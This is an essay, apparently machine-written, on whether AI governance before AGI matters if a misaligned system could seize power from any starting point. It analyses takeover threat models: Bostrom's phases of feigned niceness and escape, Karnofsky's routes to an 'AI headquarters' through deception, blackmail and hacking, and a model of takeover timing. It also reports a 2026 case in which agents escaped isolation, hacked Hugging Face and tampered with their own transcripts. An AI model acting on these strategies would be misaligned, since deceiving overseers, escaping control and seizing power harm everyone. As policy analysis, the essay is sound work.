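# Does governing AI before AGI arrives improve the outcome if dangerous systems could gain power anyway?

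## What is the argument that early AI governance makes no difference?

AI governance is the effort to steer how companies, armies and governments build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, treaties, company commitments and public bodies. Part of it concerns systems far more capable than people, and the chance that humans could lose control of them. Some sceptics argue that rules made before such systems exist can change little, because a system capable enough to be a threat would gain power wherever people first used it. A harsher version of this view is that the rules also do damage.

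### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a skilled human can do at a computer. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short. The forum post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that AGI able to do science and engineering would vastly outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". That would leave little time to write rules after AGI arrives.

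A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Many such systems would be harmless. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The sceptical argument concerns dangerous systems, meaning misaligned systems capable enough to threaten human control if they tried. Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world and humans cannot take it back. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky writes of "total civilizational defeat" and thinks that systems of human ability might cause it, so a dangerous system need not be a superintelligence.

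A system's first deployment is the setting in which people first use it, including what it can access there and who controls it. A model first used in a sealed laboratory, where a few researchers read its output, has a different first deployment from the same model first used to run a bank's payments or plan an air force's missions.

Interim governance covers the laws, treaties, company commitments and oversight bodies that people set up before AGI exists. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers to assess and reduce threats that include loss of control. A treaty might ban states from building certain systems, as the Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from making biological weapons. A company's safety framework is a published policy that ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. For instance, a developer might promise not to release any model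 that can break into a power company's network until the model's defences against misuse have passed a test. Evaluation institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are public bodies that test what AI systems can do. The UK institute also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the review recommends such tests alongside incident reporting.

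### Bogosian's statement

Kyle Bogosian stated the central thought plainly, though in passing, in *On AI weapons*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (kbog, 2019). The essay asks whether lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, would do more good than harm. He thought good was somewhat more likely. One objection he addressed was that an unfriendly advanced AI might hack the weapons and turn them on people.

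He replied that keeping weapons away from such a system would hardly limit it, because in the long run it could capture resources by manipulating people, breaking into computers, using nanotechnology or biotechnology, building its own robots, or using means that humans do not yet know about. He wrote that a superintelligent agent "would probably not be limited by human precautions". He added that people in AI safety seldom propose making the whole world less vulnerable to superintelligence, because they assume that little can stop such a system once it is on the internet.

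Bogosian relied little on this argument and called the near term the more relevant issue. In that period, he thought autonomous weapons might be no less secure than the fighter jets and power plants people already rely on. He considered human enemies by far the largest hacking risk, and one that armies have their own reasons to guard against. In the same essay, he supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, and he wanted the debate to turn to who would control such weapons in a domestic power struggle. Both positions make sense only if some early decisions matter, at least for the years before superintelligence.

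An earlier post by Bogosian, from around the time of an August 2017 appeal to the United Nations for a ban on these weapons, has nearly the same passage on hacking. In it he also remarks that AGI would have such broad uses that restricting it in one or two domains would probably make little difference. He bases this on a separate argument about rivalry between states. A country that gave up AI weapons, he argues, would still compete to use AI in its economy, and military power rests on economic power. Even if he is right about narrow rules, it does not follow that a rule covering every use of AGI would also make little difference.

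The argument that interim governance of any kind makes little difference extends what Bogosian wrote about weapons. It is worth considering on its own merits.

### The argument in steps

1. A dangerous system would gain power from any starting point.
2. Interim governance mainly changes the starting point.
3. So interim governance makes little difference to who ends up with power, or to how well things turn out.

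Behind step 1 stands what can go by the name of the independence claim: first deployment makes little difference to who ends up with power once AGI exists. The stronger version of the argument adds that governance has costs. If the benefits are close to nothing, even modest costs leave the world worse off. Bogosian's essay has an instance of this. He expected campaigns against AI weapons to take hold mostly in liberal democracies, and so to weaken those countries against China and Russia without disarming anyone else. (Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, takes the opposite view in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, where he treats governing them as practice for governing AGI.)

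The word "any" makes step 1 a strong claim. It requires that a dangerous system could take over from every place where people might switch one on, not just from inside a large company's servers. Some writers do believe this. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) comes close to stating step 1 outright in the second of the 43 reasons he gives in *AGI Ruin* for expecting AGI to be lethal. He argues that a mind with enough cognitive power needs only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to bootstrap itself to overpowering capabilities, without relying on human infrastructure. An ordinary internet connection would be enough. His argument doesn't cover a system with no channel to the world at all, but this exception matters less than it seems to, because a system whose output nobody reads is of no use to anyone.

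Step 1 also requires that the system still work after the struggle, because humans could lose and the system could fail too. Yudkowsky has described everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, objects that a system that did this starting from something like present society would probably doom itself as well, because it would still depend on what humans do. For step 1 to hold, the system must either be able to operate without human labour or keep that labour going while it builds a replacement. How long that takes could vary a good deal with the conditions it starts from.

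Step 2 holds only if rules mostly affect where people use a system, with what access and under whose control, and have little effect on which systems get built. A ban on AI in weapons fits that description well, but a treaty against training certain systems does not, nor does a safety framework that makes a developer stop work on a model when tests turn out badly. The word "mainly" therefore needs a defence for each kind of rule, and Bogosian defends it in this passage only for rules about weapons.

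Even if both premises are true, step 3 follows only if changing the starting point is the only way governance could affect the outcome. The stronger conclusion also requires evidence that governance has real downsides and that they affect something that matters to the outcome, such as the lead of the more careful developers.

### Why a system might seek power

Step 1 requires that a system able to take over from anywhere would also be inclined to. The usual reason to expect this inclination comes from two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means help with almost any goal. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched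 it off, and money, computing power and information help with both curing diseases and making paperclips. Agents with very different aims would therefore have a common reason to survive and gather resources, and most of those resources would count as power.

Philosophers dispute how much this shows. Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger one is that the agent will pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that the agent will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?*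 and was also sceptical. According to Thorstad, one of Gallow's points is that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

Part of Thorstad's case is weak. He gave the language model GPT-4o a version of a well-known thought experiment, asking whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer about what it would do is poor evidence of what an agent does when acting on its own. His logical point, that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost, does not depend on this evidence.

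Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a mathematical model to reach a position between the two camps. In the model, an agent chooses between two paths. Each path gives it a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the path with the larger set gives the agent more power. Because the agent's goals are unknown, Tarsney draws the values it places on outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent then takes the path with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under each of four definitions of "larger", Tarsney finds that the agent is at least as likely to take the more powerful path as the other. If one path offers everything the other does and more, the agent can never expect to do worse by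 taking it.

But many pairs of paths cannot be ranked by power. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof. On the first path, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving equal odds of the other three. On the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first path, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Neither path simply gives more power, and an observer who does not know the agent's goals cannot predict which one it will take.

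Tarsney finds the thesis much more predictive when an agent has a good shot at absolute or near-absolute power. Most agents of the kind he models would want that, unless they could expect something very good without it or the attempt would cost them dearly. In a crowded world where even the strongest cannot hope for anything of the sort, he thinks the thesis may tell us relatively little. This bears directly on step 1, because it ties motive to opportunity. If a dangerous system really could win from any starting point, near-absolute power would always be within its reach and the temptation would be at its greatest. If its chances depend on where it starts, then so, to some extent, do its reasons to try. (All of this assumes goals drawn at random. Tarsney is careful to say that he has given no reason to think real systems will have goals like that.)

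### Three questions that people run together

Even if step 1 is true without exception, it is only about what happens once a dangerous system exists. It doesn't establish whether anyone will build such a system, or how good the outcome would be under each possible holder of power.

Thorstad sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as six premises. The first three are that by 2070 powerful, goal-directed AI will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build it, and that aligned versions will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The fourth and fifth are that some of these systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and that the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The independence claim bears only on the fourth and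 fifth premises, which concern power.

On the building question, the main uncertainty is how often training produces unintended goals, and how far they are from what developers wanted. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that failures like this, many of them in very simple systems, will grow into anything catastrophic. Tarsney summarizes the worry differently, saying that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they first deploy a system, that they have trained an unwanted tendency out of it. If so, a rule that makes developers check more carefully before deployment could lower the chance that a dangerous system ever gets a starting point, even if every starting point led to the same outcome.

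People skip the value question most often, perhaps because "takeover" sounds like a single outcome. Power might go to a system that is indifferent to people or to a few humans whose AI obeys them, or it might stay spread over many states and firms. Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales that distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment", several of which could fall well short of existential catastrophe, and Tarsney leaves open that future systems might have values close enough to ours for their power to be benign. So someone could accept that some AI system will end up in charge whatever anyone does now, and still care a great deal about which system it is and what goals its developers trained it to have.

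## Would a dangerous system gain power wherever it was first deployed?

Step 1 is the claim that a dangerous system would gain power from any starting point. Bostrom made the best-known case for a similar claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), about an AI far beyond human ability. Karnofsky later argued that AI of roughly human ability would be enough if there were a great deal of it.

### Bostrom's six abilities

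*Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out six abilities that Bostrom thought might be especially important to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and get out of human control
- hacking, to steal computers, money and infrastructure
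- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn money for all the rest

Bostrom calls these superpowers. By his definition, an AI has one only if it is substantially better at that kind of work than the rest of global civilization combined.

Any restriction on first deployment withholds something, such as weapons, money, computers or contact with the outside world, but the six listed abilities include a way to get each of these. A system without weapons could design some, and in Bogosian's view, withholding autonomous weapons would hardly hinder an unfriendly AI. A system without money could earn or steal it, and one without an internet connection could try to persuade the people who read its output to give it one. The system wouldn't need all six abilities at the start, because some can produce others. For example, an AI highly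 skilled at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills.

Bostrom imagines a takeover in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. Second, it takes over most of that work and causes an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. Third, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and escapes human control if it has to. It acts openly only in the fourth phase, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

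The second phase matters most, since that is when the system would gain whichever abilities it lacked. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge, on preliminary evidence, that an intelligence explosion is possible. Much of their case depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more and better AI researchers, but new discoveries also get harder to make. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growth in research labour outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. They cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

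The computing power developers need to test new ideas may well be another bottleneck. If those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's account of how a system could gain power from any starting point therefore applies to a system that has already gone through an intelligence explosion, and it is unclear how many systems would do so.

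### Karnofsky's count of copies

Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) argues that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. The danger comes from the number of copies its developer could run.

Training a system of this kind takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one running copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. He takes these figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the world. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years. A developer that used the same amount again could therefore run about 300 million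 copies for a year each.

He says this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. He regards it as only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on how to run more copies on the same machines. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies.

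The result depends on the ratio between two guesses. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her central figure for running and his own figure for training, the count would fall to about 30 million. (He notes that using her central assumptions throughout would push it up instead, presumably because a system that is harder to train leaves its developer with more hardware to run copies on.)

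His estimate also described a system that might exist around 2036. More recent estimates start from real hardware. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the number at about 7 million, counting only work on tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, first estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) It then worked out in two ways how many tokens correspond to a day of human work:

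- People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people.
- On software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had timed with human workers, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a day's work. That gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Combining the two gave the median of 7 million and a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Karnofsky's number is at the very top of that range.

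A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new hardware could run, based on shipments of the fast memory that limits AI chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. No single developer would have all of this hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

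These numbers may also be too high for the first human-level system. Developers have been getting more ability out of models by letting them compute for longer on each problem. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, a system that needs a hundred times as much computing power to run can start with only a hundredth as many copies, and it may also be slower than a person. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the assumption that a developer would use its training cluster to run millions of copies, because a developer in a hurry to train the next system would want those chips for research. Even a million workers are useful only if someone can divide up the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of doing this could hold back even fully automated AI research.

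A developer that trained a human-level system on today's hardware would more likely start with millions of copies than with hundreds of millions. Chan and colleagues also write of "at least millions" of top researchers, assuming running costs like today's. This would be a larger skilled workforce than any company has, but Karnofsky bases his conclusion on a comparison with the human population, which is far larger.

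His argument therefore depends on a period of growth, which could be fast. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity. At 4.6× a year, 7 million copies would become 300 million in about two and a half years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that developers could run 25 times as many copies after a year if they used all of that year's growth to run more copies and none to make them more capable. But for much of this period the copies would still be running on machines that people own, and people would have to let the growth continue.

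### Wide deployment and restricted deployment

Karnofsky takes up the problem of ownership in an appendix, where he considers two very different starting points.

In the first scenario, people use AI everywhere because it is profitable. The developer runs huge numbers of copies, and companies then use them in management, transport and perhaps the operation of military drones. The systems are hostile, but they mostly behave and wait, as people planning a revolt might avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Most of the servers are in a few places, which people could attack or switch off, so the systems need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build equipment.

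He suggests several ways the systems could get a headquarters. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later, and have them buy or rent property in their own names. They could find security holes in the developer's servers and make every copy appear to be working for the company while many worked on something else. If they already operated weapons, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. A headquarters could then grow until attacking it did not seem worthwhile, as is the case with many small countries now. Its real purpose might stay unclear for a long time.

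In the second case, people move slowly and give human-level AI only a tiny part of the world's computing power. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways more dangerous than the first case, and he borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Most of the world's hardware would be free for other uses, and anyone able to buy or rent a lot of it could run many AIs. A single system that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could find some human allies, earn money and rent more servers. To an outsider, this might look like a few people running a trading strategy on rented servers. The system would also have few other AIs competing with it for hardware.

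Hardware trends give this some support. Most AI chips are outside the leading laboratories, though Epoch AI expects that those laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. If people held back human-level AI for several years, the chips outside their control could run far more copies of it at the end than at the start.

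Still, the second case does not show that restriction is useless. It depends on a system finding enough security holes to get loose, and a rule requiring better security would directly address that weakness. Karnofsky thinks such an escape is likely enough to worry about, given the state of cybersecurity in 2022. The two cases show that a system *could* take over from either starting point, but step 1 requires that it *would*. Nothing in the appendix suggests that takeover is equally likely from both.

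### Switching the servers off

The simplest objection is that people can cut the power to the data centres AI systems depend on. Karnofsky answers that the systems could set up their own headquarters, and he thinks "a relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of them.

Hiding a large population of digital workers looks hard for now, but may not stay hard for long. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, OpenAI ran its 7 million digital workers on hardware equal to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or roughly 15 workers per chip. At that rate, a hidden population of one million would need nearly 70,000 chips, and a facility of that size is hard to pass off as a small trading firm. If hardware needs then fell as fast as prices have, about 5,000 chips would be enough a year later. These numbers are only illustrative, because the workers in Epoch AI's estimate can't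 do everything a person can, and a human-level system might need much more hardware per copy.

Karnofsky's point about what people would lose in a shutdown is stronger. If dangerous systems were widely deployed, stopping them would mean switching off the machines that run people's companies. People might hesitate to do that, especially if the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and a hostile system would have good reason to keep it ambiguous.

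### Rival AI systems and early warnings

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps no one system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky accepts this as an answer to many frightening stories about AI. But he thinks it doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity.

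This is the weakest part of his argument, because he assumes that AI systems would cooperate. He asks the reader to suppose that people consistently build systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. Systems from rival developers could want incompatible things, and one that expected to do badly under another's rule would have a reason to warn people about that other system. But developers use similar methods, which might give their systems similar aims, and copies of a single system would have even more in common.

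A balance between rivals also works only while they stay roughly equal. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, although they also say the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts they would be enough. He notes that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. The comparison is flawed because a civil war divides a population, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have strong reasons to unite against it once they knew what was happening. But they might not know, because a system in Bostrom's third phase looks just like a well-behaved one, and Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

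### Physical limits

Although software can spread in minutes, machines take time to build. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Factories would still have to build each robot from physical components, so production would lag behind the robots' abilities. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because running experiments and setting up supply chains for unusual materials take time.

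Karnofsky replies that AIs without bodies could hire or persuade people to act for them, or operate existing robots and military equipment. He asks how safe anyone would feel if a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

Physical limits also hold back defenders, sometimes more than the attacker. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it one person at a time.

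The example shows how a system might do terrible damage, but doing damage is easier than gaining lasting control. As AI Impacts pointed out, a system that still depended on human work would need to keep some people alive. Slow robot production would prolong that dependence and give people more time to notice. A takeover might therefore be slower than Bostrom pictured, though a system that already controlled factories would need less time.

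### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability does not by itself give a system power. A system might be excellent at planning and still be unable to move money, give orders or operate machines unless someone lets it.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom argues that a fairly small gain in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the world. Davis answers that the much larger gain before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it compared more as an elephant does to a mouse.

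One member of the reading group went further, arguing that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now and that nearly all of the difference in what they can do comes from knowledge built up since. Another replied that early humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both points seem right, but the first is less reassuring than it looks, because developers train a modern AI model on a large part of what people have written down, so it doesn't start with as little knowledge as early humans had.

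Power also depends on other people's cooperation. Wealth held in electronic records, for example, has value only as long as others honour it. The same group discussed an AI that traded so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. One participant thought people would close the stock markets for good and go back to signing paperwork in person rather than accept this.

Karnofsky could accept all of this, since in his first case the systems get most of their power from people who hand it over in the course of ordinary business. But this makes the objection serious for step 1. If a system's power comes largely from what people let it do, then what they let it do at the start matters. A defender of step 1 has to argue that a capable enough system could always get the rest of its power by theft or persuasion, and nobody has shown that for AI of merely human ability.

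### What AI agents did in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute runs controlled tests of some of the skills a system could use to gain power. It tests models on simulated network attacks and on the individual skills that self-replication would require, but cautions that success in these tests may not carry over to real conditions.

Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, describe an incident in July 2026 that happened outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 of its agents, each isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorization. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

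Some of this fits Karnofsky's account well. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to work together. The attempt to tamper with the transcripts resembles a crude version of the false appearances that he thinks hostile systems might create on a company's servers.

The case is weaker evidence about rival systems, because all the agents belonged to one company, and weaker still about takeover. The agents left the environment OpenAI had assigned them, which is the first thing a restricted system would have to do in Karnofsky's second case. To gain lasting power, they would also have needed servers that OpenAI could not switch off, money to keep them running, and a way to keep both after people found out. The incident does not show that they could get any of these. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure,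 in persistent networks that are difficult to contain, which would be much closer to the headquarters Karnofsky describes.

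## When does it matter where, and in whose hands, AI is first deployed?

Karnofsky describes how a system might take over after wide deployment and after very restricted deployment. He doesn't say how much longer a takeover would take from a poor starting point than from a good one, or whether people could use the extra time. A simple model shows what the answer depends on.

### A model of starting access

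Suppose that takeover requires an amount R of resources, counting computing power, money, equipment and human helpers as if they were a single thing. First deployment gives a system a smaller amount, A. If the system can double its resources every d months, it has to do so log₂(R/A) times before it has enough:

months needed = d × log₂(R/A)

A system that starts with 1/1,024 of what it needs must double that amount ten times. If it starts with eight times as much, it needs only seven doublings. Skipping those three doublings saves it a year if the doubling time, d, is four months, but only three days if d is one day.

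Defenders would also improve. They might fix security holes, guard data centres better and use AI systems of their own, so that the amount a system needs for takeover doubles every D months. After t months the system has A × 2^(t/d) and needs R × 2^(t/D). Setting these equal gives:

months needed = log₂(R/A) ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

If d is not shorter than D, the system never catches up. The table gives some results. All the numbers are illustrations.

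| System's resources double every | Resources needed for takeover double every | Time starting from 1/1,024 | Time starting from 1/128 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | (no growth) | 10 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| 4 months | (no growth) | 40 months | 28 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 60 months | 42 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 120 months | 84 months | 36 months |
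| 4 months | 4 months | never | never | – |

First deployment therefore matters more the slower the system grows, and more still when defences grow almost as fast as the system does.

When growth is slow, starting access can change who wins as well as when, because a system that needs longer also has more time to make a mistake. This weakens a possible defense of the independence claim, that a system that wins three years late has still won. Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of noticing the system and stopping it. A system that needs 40 months has about a 13% chance of getting that far, and one that needs 28 months has about a 24% chance. If resources double every day, the chance is at least 98% from either starting point.

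Nobody knows what d would be. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, which is a doubling every five and a half months. That growth came from an industry buying chips and improving software with its customers' money, and the capacity of a system working against its owners might grow much more slowly. It might also grow faster for a while if the system stole capacity that others had built, which is why Karnofsky worried about idle hardware under restricted deployment.

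The model's largest simplification is that it treats all resources as a single quantity. A system with money could rent servers within minutes but would need years to build a drone factory. A deployment that gives a system something slow to build could therefore save it far more than three doublings.

### Three views of AI

Whether to expect fast or slow growth depends on what form advanced AI will take. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes three perspectives on that question, which differ on where the opportunities for governance lie.

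From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is one AI agent, or a few, with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. Dafoe thinks this perspective is most illuminating if AI progress is very fast, as in an intelligence explosion, which is the top row of the table, where starting access makes a difference of days. Even then, he thinks governance could help, primarily by giving the groups most likely to build superintelligence good safety expertise, a good culture and a sound organisation before they start. Easing the race would also help, because developers who believe they are in a winner-takes-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. These measures affect how developers build the system, so they would be worth taking even if its starting access made no difference.

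The ecology perspective considers a large and varied population of AI systems instead of a single agent. Some resemble agents, and others resemble services or corporations. Dafoe's first example is Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace biological humans economically and there is no particular moment when a superintelligence takes over. His second is Eric Drexler's view. Drexler expects many AI services, each superhuman at a narrow task, and thinks these would be easier to build safely than one general agent. In either world, a system trying to gain power would have to outgrow other AI systems as well as people. The rules under which all of them trade, compete and hold property would affect how much power it gained.

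In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Dafoe says this is closest to what most economists and policy analysts think. Even fairly ordinary AI could reduce the share of income that goes to workers, make surveillance and repression cheaper, and undermine nuclear stability. Many of these harms would be what he calls structural. The combustion engine, for example, helped cause urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name one person who could have prevented them by being more careful. Because such harms have no last moment when someone could step in, governance has to work through many earlier decisions on matters such as competition policy and arms control.

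Dafoe regards the perspectives as compatible and wants research on all of them. He compares the indirect causes of catastrophe to smoking, because policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. His 2020 essay does not settle which perspective is closest to the truth, but step 1 describes only the superintelligence perspective. Someone who thinks that perspective has a two-thirds chance of being right (again an illustration) should discount the benefits of rules about deployment by up to two-thirds, which leaves at least a third of those benefits.

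### Weapons and infrastructure

Bogosian doubted that withholding weapons would make much difference. Weapons are slow to build, so under the model he seems right only if a system could quickly get an equivalent by other means.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke ask in a book chapter whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, meaning at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They think lethal autonomous weapons are unlikely to do this on their own in the near future. They discuss an estimate by Aguirre, who supposes that a small armed drone costs $100, that half the drones fail and that delivery doubles the cost. An attack causing 100,000 casualties would then cost $40 million. A single Minuteman III missile with its three nuclear warheads costs a similar amount, $48.5 million, so drones are not obviously a bargain for a state that already has nuclear weapons.

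Production was the tighter limit. According to a 2019 forecast, armies around the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. People bought around 5 million consumer drones in 2020 alone, so a government that converted civilian factories could have made far more weapons than the forecast implied. These figures are old and a poor guide to how many armed drones the world could make today.

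Maas and colleagues also report an argument by the risk researcher Alexey Turchin, who has written on drone swarms with David Denkenberger. Turchin thinks swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, perhaps less than a dollar each, defences against them lagged, and armies adopted swarms as a strategic offensive weapon. More advanced technologies such as AGI would also have to arrive late.

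The condition about AGI is the most important here because, although Turchin is mainly concerned with what people might do with swarms, the timing also affects what a dangerous system could capture. There may be few autonomous weapons if AGI comes soon, but after decades of production there could be very large stocks of them, along with armies accustomed to letting software choose targets. Defenders could also use some of those weapons against the system. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore do more to limit a dangerous system if AGI comes late, which would also leave the most time to negotiate one.

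Maas and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the greater danger. They describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

- Armies could let AI systems authorise launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. Leaders might rush merely because they believe the other side's AI is fast.
- Failures could spread from AI in connected systems, such as electrical grids or intelligence databases.
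- Disinformation made with AI could mislead the people deciding whether to launch.
- Hackers using AI could break into nuclear command systems.
- Better tracking of submarines could tempt one state to strike first, or make another fear that it would.

Only the first of these involves giving AI a say over launches. The chapter found few states interested in doing that, and senior American officials had said they would always keep a human in the decision. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an uncomfortable precedent. If it detected signs of an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a small number of human operators still involved. But even if every state promised to keep a human in the decision and did so, the other five routes would remain open.

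None of the six requires AGI, but some would give a dangerous system more opportunities to cause harm. Maas and colleagues discuss catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets off a nuclear war between two states, for instance by attacking one state's command systems. A misaligned AI could in principle be the third party, and it would need no weapons of its own. This partly supports Bogosian, because denying the AI weapons would not rule out such an attack. But the AI would still need access to the command systems, which depends on what armies have connected to them beforehand. An AI that still depended on human labour would also have a reason not to start such a war.

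The same goes for civilian infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an attack in which hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Infrastructure operators often leave known security holes open for years, sometimes because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An AI agent with only an internet connection might exploit these holes, so restricting its official permissions would not be enough. Closing the holes would reduce what every such agent could reach, wherever people first deployed it.

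### Losing power without a fight

Deploying AI first can give someone a head start in a struggle for power, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could also lose power without a struggle. In what they call gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This requires neither a sudden jump in AI abilities nor a system that plots against anyone. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, attention and consent, and that AI could supply substitutes for all three.

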